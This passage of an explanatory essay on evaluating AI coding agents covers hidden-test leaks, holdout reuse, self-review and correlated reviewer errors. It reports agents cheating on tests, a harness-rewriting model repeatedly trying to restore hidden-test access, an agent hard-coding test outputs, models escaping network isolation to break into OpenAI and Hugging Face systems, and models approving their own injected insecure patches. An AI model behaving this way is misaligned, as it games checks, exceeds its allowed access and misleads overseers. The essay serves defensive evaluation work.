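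Network access extends the same problem to everything that anyone has published. But blocking it can also cut off images and discussions that bug reports often link to and that an honest agent needs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* describes this loss and accepts it as smaller than the risk of a leak. Blocking is also not enough. *Coding or Cheating?* cites evidence that agents still cheat with the network disabled, and that prompts naming the forbidden channels reduce the cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI says a primary driver was the models' attempts to look up solutions online.

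### Harness code that can fetch the tests

A harness controls what a model sees, so a system that can edit its own harness may be able to give its model the hidden tests. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model while a second model repeatedly rewrote the harness around it. A rewrite could have copied the hidden tests into the coding model's context, which would have raised the score without improving the model or the useful parts of the harness.

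Chen and colleagues turned off access to the hidden tests in the starting harness and added a gate that rejects attempts to restore it. In a separate search with the coding model held fixed, the second model made six proposals over six rounds, and the gate rejected all of them for trying to restore test access. The researchers also inspected the code of five harnesses admitted in the main run and found no access to the tests.

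They caution that reading the code doesn't rule out other channels, and that six rejections don't give a general success rate for such attempts. The results also don't show that both safeguards are necessary. A gate that rejected everything would also have rejected all six, although the five admissions in the main run suggest that this one doesn't. The result is best read as a sign that a search will target the tests, perhaps repeatedly, when its edits can reach them.

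### Leaks through the score alone

Even if a team closes all of these channels, picking the winner of a search still inflates its score, as it did for the fifty reviewer prompts. If fifty candidates each have a true pass rate of 70%, and the team scores each one independently on 100 held-out cases, the highest score will average about 80%, even with no leaked answers.

For $k$ equally good candidates with true pass rate $p$ and $n$ cases, the expected inflation of the best score is roughly

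$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the typical chance error of one score, here 4.6 percentage points. The factor $c_k$ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 for ten to 2.2 for the fifty prompts and 3.2 for a thousand. On 100 cases, the best of ten would score about 77% and the best of a thousand about 84%. On 400 cases, the best of fifty would score about 75%. If the team then scored the winner on cases not used to choose it, the expected score would be 70%.

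The bias can be larger when each candidate builds on the results of the previous ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data. The training set and the holdout each contain 10,000 examples, and each example has 10,000 numerical features and a label assigned by a coin flip. No classifier can do better than 50% on new data of this kind. An imaginary analyst keeps the features that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout is above 63%.

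By chance, each chosen feature slightly favors the right answer on those 10,000 held-out examples, and the 500 small effects add up. An agent does much the same when it tries new lines in a reviewer prompt one at a time and keeps those that raise the held-out score. Chen and colleagues list this risk for their own harness search.

### Why less feedback helps

Dwork and colleagues explain the remedy with a counting argument. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, it can lead an agent to at most $2^b$ different next candidates. Suppose each candidate has a probability of at most $\beta$ of looking good on the holdout by luck. Then the probability that the agent's actual choice looks good by luck is at most $2^b\beta$, so fewer bits of feedback give a smaller bound.

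When a reviewer is tested on 100 held-out cases, a single overall pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information about the answers. A score from 0 to 100 reveals up to 6.7 bits, and a list of which cases passed reveals up to 100. If the reviewer labels each change as either defective or clean, that list gives it the entire answer key, because it knows its own answers and can reverse the ones marked wrong.

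Thresholdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, gives out information about the holdout data only when it is needed. The analyst measures something on the training data, such as a candidate's accuracy, and the method compares it with the same measurement on the holdout. If the two are close, the method returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the holdout figure is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself noisy, the method returns the holdout figure with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The method stops answering when the budget runs out.

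The theorem concerns $m$ questions, a budget of $B$ disagreements, and a tolerance $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\beta$ (here $\beta$ is the allowed chance of failure), every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth as long as fewer than $B$ questions have overfitted, provided that the holdout has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

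cases, up to a constant factor. The first part is what the team would need anyway for $m$ questions fixed in advance. The second part is the price of letting each question depend on earlier answers, and it grows with the number of overfitted questions much faster than with the total number. A team can therefore ask a great many questions if few of them overfit. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout stopped the false 63% from appearing, though with looser settings than the proof requires.

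In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) solve a narrower problem, the public ranking in a machine learning competition. Participants submit repeatedly and can use each score to tune the next submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five percentage points, a participant can receive only about 20 new scores, however many submissions they make.

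Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ after $k$ submissions. No method can do better than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. The worst-case error of the system then in use at Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough to choose a winner but leaves the quality of the other submissions unknown.

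These proofs are less useful for deciding how large a small company's holdout should be. For 50 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound requires more than 30,000 cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the best score is within 10 points of the truth. For 50 candidates fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 380. Worst-case bounds are pessimistic, and real reuse can be much milder. In the real Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt examined, there was little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking differed little from Kaggle's. The proofs in both papers also require the holdout cases to be independent draws from the same source as future cases, but a company's next hundred pull requests may look quite different from its last hundred.

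The principle applies here better than the numbers do. A gate can withhold the exact held-out score and report only whether a candidate beat the current version by the required margin. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts its answers to yes or no. But a limit on each agent isn't enough to limit the team. Twenty parallel agents that can read each other's notes are in effect one participant with twenty accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

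### A practical holdout policy

Wahi's code-quality reviewer shows why the cases used for tuning can't also be the final test. After being tuned on 15 directories, the reviewer matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them. It did so on 51.9% of all 54 directories, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Part of that gap may exist because engineers set the reference scores for the 15 and a model set them for the rest.

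A team should therefore split its cases once, before the search begins. Wahi first runs the starting version on the whole suite, then sets aside about a fifth of the cases, with the same mix of passes and failures as the full suite. Near-duplicates belong on the same side of the split. If two stored changes contain the same bug, for example, training on one reveals the answer to the other.

Then the team freezes the split so nobody can move an awkward case out of the holdout halfway through. Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded cryptographic fingerprints of their data and scoring files before any run, which makes later changes to either detectable. The answers are safest on a machine that the system under review can't reach.

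During the search, the held-out cases should yield only an aggregate result. In Wahi's design, the models that diagnose failures and write new prompts receive only training cases. A separate coordinator runs the held-out cases and extracts the pass rate, but never reads the individual failures. It raises a warning if the training score rises while the held-out score stays level or falls. Checking the held-out score repeatedly in this way is reasonable as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions.

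The policy makes debugging harder because engineers who look up which held-out case failed must then remove that case from the holdout. A case must also leave the holdout if its answer or detailed result appears in a prompt, log, failure report or memory file that the system can read. Deleting the file isn't enough, since a candidate may already have copied the answer into its own instructions and passed it on to later versions. A retired case can still serve as a training example or an ordinary regression test.

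A team can replace leaked cases with defects from new pull requests, which earlier candidates could not have seen. Chen and colleagues similarly trained on tasks dated before 2026 and tested on 110 tasks dated after March 2026. If the team can't work out which cases leaked, it is safer to replace the whole holdout and discard the affected runs. A team that expects to do this regularly needs a reserve of untouched cases.

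### What four to eight cases can show

Many teams won't have enough cases for a good holdout. Most of Wahi's holdouts contain four to eight cases, so a single case can change the score by between 12 and 25 percentage points. Wahi treats the result as a warning of a possible problem, and skips the holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

One prompt edit in Wahi's runs cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Eight held-out cases would almost certainly reveal a drop that large, because a candidate with a true pass rate of 33% would pass seven or more of them less than 1% of the time.

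Eight cases often fail to show which of two candidates is better when the difference between them is of ordinary size. If one candidate's true pass rate is 70% and another's is 80%, and their chance errors are independent, the worse one scores at least as well about 43% of the time. A perfect score is also weak evidence of a high true rate. A candidate with a true rate of 69% passes all eight cases about one time in twenty, and a candidate with a true rate of 47% passes all of four cases about as often.

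Even Wahi's largest holdout is small, with 19 cases. After one round of optimisation, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

A large holdout can still have too few cases of one kind to test how well a system handles them. Of the 107 held-out recordings in Askarbekuly and colleagues' study, only two contained no recitation, and the program was supposed to reject those. One Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error score. That mistake accounts for Codex's worse average on the full score, 0.251 against Claude's 0.121, even though Codex did better on everything else. In the reviewer example, if only two of the 40 held-out changes involve a security flaw,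 the holdout provides almost no evidence of whether the new prompt still finds security flaws.

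## When the author of a change also reviews it

Even with an untouched judge and a sealed holdout, a team may be relying on the author of a change to say whether it is good. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a media company for engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 82% also said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. That review can be incomplete, as 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which the agent may also have written.

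GitHub's public records show little human review of pull requests opened by AI agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in fairly popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from agents, so 84% had no visible human participation. But a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no review in these records, and an agent's review isn't necessarily by the agent that wrote the change. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, visible human participation was about equally low for both, at 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

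A second count gives a very different impression. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests, in which a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing in 78.9% of cases. Part of the difference may arise because Raida and Hou looked at who committed edits as well as who reviewed. The developer who did both may also have given the agent its task, and would then review the change with the same understanding of that task.

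*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of self-review. It covers 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, 8.8% of which had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269 (some had both). GitHub's Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product cases, while Cursor has none and Claude Code has ten, so the total largely reflects how one company set up its product. The data exclude human reviews and identify products rather than models. One product can run several models, and two products can share one. The data also don't show whether the reviewer could see the author's conversation, which matters a great deal.

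### When the tests become the target

An agent that validates its own work writes code and tests, then makes repairs until everything passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways this can fail. In one, passing the tests becomes the agent's goal. It stops as soon as the visible tests pass, even though many more programs pass a finite set of tests than meet the specification.

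Suppose the visible tests for the payment patch send a charge, resend it one minute later, and expect the customer to pay once. A patch that blocks repeat charges for two minutes would pass, and so would one that blocks them for ten minutes or one that only recognises the order number used in the test. All three would charge the customer twice if the network came back after 15 minutes and the charge was resent, but nothing in the loop prompts the agent to find that out.

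Sion and April measure this failure with the *evaluation gap*:

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}}=P(\text{passes the visible suite})-P(\text{passes the hidden suite})$$

The hidden suite is a holdout based on the same specification as the visible tests. If 95 of 100 patches pass every visible test and 70 pass every hidden test, the gap is 25 percentage points.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on 30 large programming tasks by comparing the shares of visible and hidden tests that each program passed. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, but their hidden scores varied widely. On a database task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables, group rows and filter groups separately,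 but failed when a single query needed all three.

The gap was wider for one attempt at a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a machine can run. The agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. This scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

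Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is misleading, because they also found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose parts worked alone but not together. The hidden tests are also harder, so an agent that doesn't exploit the visible tests but can't build the whole system produces a gap too. The cause makes little difference for a gate, since the visible score overstates the program's quality either way.

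The gap was larger on larger projects. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Showing the agents more of the combined tests reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it on the compiler task by 25 points.

The gap can disappear with a strong agent and a clear specification. In Sion and April's main study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, each from ten written requirements, and its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. In a pilot on 20 short tasks, one program failed its hidden suite, but only because the suite required behaviour that the specification had left open. The formula counts that failure as a gap even though the agent did nothing wrong, so someone also has to check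 the hidden tests against the specification.

### One misreading in the code and the tests

An agent can misread the specification even when it tries to meet it rather than exploit weaknesses in the visible tests. The payment agent might use its ten-minute rule to write a test that requires the system to charge only once when a customer buys two identical coffees five minutes apart. The patch passes because the code and the test follow the same rule. The test would also reject a later patch that correctly charged for both coffees.

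In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much an author's code influences the tests that author writes. They had five models write solutions to short Python problems and, for each problem, kept the wrong solution whose fault was hardest to detect. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

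Showing the model the faulty code cut its tests' detection rate by nearly half. But tests written without the code still missed three quarters of the faults. In some of those cases, the model may have misread the problem the same way twice. In others, the tests may not have included an input that exposed the fault. The two detection rates don't show how often each happened.

A model can also repeat its mistake when it judges finished code in a separate call. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what they do. For example, `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. On the 20 programs with differences of this kind, the models changed the behaviour in 262 attempts (39.7%).

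Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old and new code and asked whether the behaviour was the same, without saying who had written the new version. The models approved 83 of their own 262 errors, or 31.7%. About half the models approved none of their errors, while one approved all of its errors. In one answer, that model explained that the two versions of Python divide differently, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the code used the same division sign.

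A low miss rate alone doesn't make a model a good reviewer, since a model that rejected everything would also miss nothing. Several of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment still shows that a reviewer can miss its own error even when its context doesn't include the earlier conversation or identify the work as its own. A different model may catch such an error, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses "blind spot" for a defect that one reviewer model misses and another finds.

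### Tests that cover only what the author thought of

The remaining failure can occur even when the code is correct. Suppose the payment agent replaces its ten-minute rule with an idempotency key, a label that the shop attaches to each purchase so that the payment service can recognise a resend. The agent correctly ties each key to the customer's account, so a resend counts as a repeat even if the customer has logged out and back in. Two separate coffee purchases have different keys.

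However, all the agent's tests resend the charge within one login. Months later, another change ties the keys to the login session, and a customer who logs in again after a network failure can now pay twice. The original patch was correct, but its tests are too weak to catch the new bug, so they all still pass.

Sion and April saw this with almost the same fault. Their agent correctly tied the keys to the user in every run, but never tested that it had. When they planted a fault that tied the keys to the session instead, all the agent's tests passed. The tests also passed with a similar fault in how the service split long lists into pages. This was the only one of the three failures they observed. A separate verifier in a fresh context did better.

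A team that checks only whether the current patch works would miss this problem. It appears when someone relies on old tests to judge a new change, for example when the gate for changed requirements runs them on new code.

### Self-attribution bias

In all three failures, the author lacks some knowledge or test. A model can also judge its own work too leniently even when it is able to see the fault. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

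The experiment covered ten models and varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a user message in a new context. In the "previous turn" version, the same patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model wrote a patch and rated it within a single reply. Coding tools often work in one of the last two ways, because asking a follow-up question is simple and lets the system reuse computation already done on the conversation.

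In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models fix bugs from SWE-bench and rate their own patches for correctness, and used the benchmark's tests to determine which patches were correct. They summarised the ratings with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

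GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect patch, GPT-5 would therefore put about one pair in the wrong order in a new context, eight when the patch was in a previous turn, and 11 in the same turn.

The drop occurred because GPT-5 raised its ratings of incorrect patches more than its ratings of correct ones. If it had added one point to every rating, a team could have corrected for this by raising the pass mark by one point. Because the increase was uneven, some incorrect patches now have the same ratings as correct ones, and no pass mark can separate them.

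The effect on approvals was larger in a security experiment. Khullar and colleagues used prompt injection, planting unsafe requests in code comments that appeared to come from a maintainer. They kept only the cases where the model complied and wrote an insecure patch, then asked it whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

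The harm from a fivefold increase depends on the starting rate. The hypothetical gate described earlier passes 10% of bad candidates. If the increase applied to all bad candidates, the gate would pass 50% of them, and the share of bad changes among those put into use would rise from 2.6% to 11.6%. This is only an illustration, because the experiment covered one kind of bad patch.

In a simulation where models handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

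The bias depended on whether the patch appeared as something the model had already done. Telling a model in a new context that it had written the patch typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so a general preference for anything labeled as its own work doesn't fit the results. Hasty judgment doesn't fit them either, because giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget made no consistent difference.

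The bias was also much weaker when another model had written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, placed in the conversation as though they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. If people or other models wrote the 200 stored changes the team is using to test its new reviewer prompt, the reviewer may score well on all of them and still be too lenient on code it has just written. To check for this, the team has to test the reviewer on patches the reviewer wrote, in the same kind of conversation as in actual use.

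The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the conversations were short. The bias could be stronger or weaker in a long coding session, and it didn't appear for every combination of model and task. Still, starting a new context is easy, and in the GPT-5 experiment it removed almost all of the errors. It wouldn't have helped the models that Reddy and colleagues tested, which already judged in a separate call. A new context removes the commitment to earlier work, but the model has the same knowledge and gaps in both calls.

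### Do models recognise their own code?

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, in which a judge choosing between two pieces of work favours the one it wrote. Self-preference would be harder to avoid if it depended on recognition, because a model might identify its own code even in a new context. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this link in text summarisation, where models trained to recognise their own summaries also favoured them more.

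For code, the evidence points mostly to style. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models single solutions to short Python problems and asked "did you write this?" The models' balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on its own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model that never answered "yes", like GPT-5, would have scored 67%.

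When models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their accuracy was closely correlated with how often their own solution was the longer one (0.93 across 14 pairings). GPT-5, which writes long, well-documented code, picked its own solution over one by Grok 4 Fast 82% of the time, but always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution over GPT-5's only 31.5% of the time, so it usually mistook GPT-5's for its own.

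Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the code, and replaced local names with neutral ones. The programs worked as before, but GPT-5's success against Grok fell to 45%. The one clear case of self-preference also disappeared. Claude Haiku had preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's in 75% of pairs, while Gemini, judging the same pairs, had preferred Haiku's in 63%. After the changes, the figures were 48% and 49%.

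This is good evidence against these models favouring their own code because they recognise it from the code alone. It is weaker evidence about the best current models reviewing large changes, because most of the models tested were small or fast versions and their solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines. The code also still contained clues to its author. A simple trained classifier could separate GPT-5's cleaned-up solutions from other models' at least 93% of the time, so a model trained for the purpose might learn to do the same.

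A model that reviews its own patches can favor their style even if it doesn't recognize them as its own. If it tends both to write thorough documentation and to rate it highly, its patches will have an advantage unrelated to whether they work. Removing comments before review would reduce this advantage, but a reviewer sometimes needs the comments to understand the change.

The style results also don't refute self-attribution bias, because a model doesn't have to recognise its code when the conversation already shows the code as its own reply. But Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when the code shown as the model's reply was another model's patch. This is harder to reconcile with the style results, because it suggests that models respond to something in their own text. Their own text might be more familiar to them even if they can't identify it as theirs, but neither study establishes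 this.

### More comments on a product's own code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four AI products they could compare left more comments on their own code than on other code. One might expect fewer comments if the products simply approved their own work.

| Reviewing product | Average comments on other products' pull requests | Average comments on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
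| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The first three averages are 58% to 65% higher for the product's own code, but a few pull requests with very many comments produced most of the difference. If one of Copilot's own pull requests is compared with one from another product, both chosen at random, the chance that Copilot's has more comments is only 15 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. This gap was largest for Amazon Q, at 27 points.

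These numbers are evidence against the crudest form of rubber-stamping, in which a product makes few comments on its own code. They don't show that products review their own code more strictly, because the two groups of pull requests may differ in size, language and type of project, and any reviewer would comment more on larger or worse changes. A reviewer from the same product may also start in a new context, where Khullar and colleagues found little bias.

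The number of comments doesn't indicate the verdict either. A reviewer can leave eight remarks about variable names and still approve a patch that charges customers twice. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose that future work test reviewers more directly by planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing how many the same model, a related model and an independent model find.

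## How independent a second reviewer has to be

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it catches defects the first one missed. If both make mistakes for the same reasons, the second approval adds little. This can happen when they share a conversation, a model, or a maker's training methods, or when the specification misleads everyone.

| Second reviewer | Shared cause of error it removes | What can still mislead both |
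|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | None | Everything the author believed |
| Same model, fresh context | The author's conversation, reasoning and tests | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Different model, same vendor | Some gaps specific to one model | The vendor's data and training methods |
| Different vendor | That vendor's choices | Public training data, hard or ambiguous requirements |
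| Deterministic check | A model's leniency or inattention when it reads code | A wrong expected result |
| Human | Gaps that models share | Ambiguous requirements, the author's account of the change |

A deterministic check gives the same result every time for the same code, as a test with a fixed expected output should.

If a model reviews the payment agent's ten-minute rule in the same session, its earlier arguments for the rule are still in context. The same model in a fresh context may still approve the rule, and so may another vendor's model, because nobody wrote down what counts as a repeat. A test that buys two coffees and expects two charges would expose the problem immediately, but someone has to know that two charges are correct, and a person at the shop probably does.

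These separations don't replace each other. For example, a model from another vendor can still adopt the author's misunderstanding if it reads the author's whole conversation before reviewing. Sion and April add two conditions, adapted from a standard for verifying critical software: the author's process shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the reviewer, and the reviewer shouldn't gain anything from an approval.

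### The chance that both miss

Suppose two reviewers each miss a defect with probability $p$, and their misses have correlation $r$. If $r=0$, a miss by one says nothing about the other, and if $r=1$, they always miss the same defects. The probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the increase due to shared errors. With $p=0.2$, 4% of defects get past both reviewers at $r=0$ and 13.6% at $r=0.6$. Out of 1,000 defects, the first reviewer misses 200. An independent second reviewer catches 160 of those, but at $r=0.6$ it catches only 64, even though it finds 80% of all defects on its own.

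A less similar reviewer may also be a weaker one. If the two miss with different probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a team replaces the second reviewer with another vendor's model. This lowers $r$ from 0.6 to 0.2, but the new model misses half of all defects. The two reviewers now both miss the same 14% of defects, slightly more than before.

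### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work.

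In a million random tests, six programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

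In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five agent products in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

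Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting unusual faults, since one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from a single model, voting achieved 24% to 27%. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on how much failures overlapped. Failures overlapped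 more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, which are also the cases a first reviewer is likely to miss.

### Correlated errors among judges

The same pattern appears when models answer questions or judge text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies made them. In a second set of 349 models, being from the same company raised this agreement by only about seven percentage points.

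That measure concerns which wrong answer the models pick, so it can't stand in for $r$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports correlations between whether judges err, with an average of 0.39 and a range from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. For reviewers who each miss 20%, the average would mean that both miss about 10%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $r$, they carry about as much evidence as

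$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones, which for these nine is 2.2.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, and of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges whose training differed only in its random seed. Putting these correlations into the formula with $p=0.2$ suggests that changing the model would reduce the share of defects both reviewers miss from about 10% to 8%. Full independence would reduce it to 4%.

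*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.74 to 0.82, for forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This result is probably less relevant to code review, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Fresh context against the author's own tests

Sion and April's main study, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services correctly every time, also tested how well separate verifiers find defects. They preregistered the comparison, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before the runs. The services contained 46 seeded faults, each a small edit to a correct reference program. Sion and April wrote one service and its faults themselves, and two AI models from other companies wrote the rest.

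One verifier used the same model as the builder, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each started in a fresh context and first wrote tests from the specification alone. Once those tests were frozen, it read the builder's code and could add more, with up to six undetected mutants as hints. Sion and April ran each service five times and measured the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

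| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider, fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Over the five runs, the same-model verifier's tests detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one fault less often, with 34 ties. If neither set of tests had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. On the two services that Sion and April hadn't written, the split was 7 to 0, although all seven faults came from room booking.

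The clearest gain was on the payment-key and paging faults, which the builder's tests had always missed. The same-model verifier's tests caught them in six of ten cases.

A fresh context may not explain the whole gain, because the verifier also did extra work and received hints from mutants. A verifier that wrote tests from the specification, without code or hints, still detected 90.6% of the faults. That rules out the hints as the sole explanation, but the builder might also have found more faults if it had written a second round of tests.

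The verifier from another provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults, better on none, and tied on 33. This doesn't show that changing provider hurts, because Sion and April tested only one model from each company, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker test writer here. It also used only about 70,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, against 126,000 for the other verifier, so it may have done less work.

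After the runs, Sion and April discovered that their software had called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. With those tests repaired, the first comparison became 11 to 0 and the second 10 to 0. Of the same-model verifier's tests, 0.7% were actually wrong, compared with 2.3% of the other verifier's, though even a few wrong tests can block a correct program.

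*When Does a Second Model Help?* found a much smaller benefit from a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work, in which separate sessions had planted 150 errors. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that wrote the work, a difference that could easily be chance. The fresh session lacked the original request, which may have made it miss some errors. Because separate sessions had planted the errors, the session that wrote the work contained no arguments for them. In ordinary use, the writing session often contains arguments for its own errors, and self-attribution bias can then make a model reviewing its work there too lenient.

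### The case for another vendor

UT Austin's slides recommend a fresh, read-only review by another vendor's model, because a model from the same family may share the author's blind spots. The reviewer gets the change and the acceptance criteria but not the author's diagnosis. If the reviewer and author disagree, they have to produce evidence, such as a failing test, and a person decides what they can't settle.

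Zietsman (2026) gives an example of such a blind spot. A planted bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini flagged it in all five runs. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude's reviews called the swapped values correct each time. But all four models missed a medical coding rule in every run. Another vendor's model can supply knowledge that the first lacks, but a rule missing from both has to come from a specification. These were small demonstrations with bugs chosen to be obscure.

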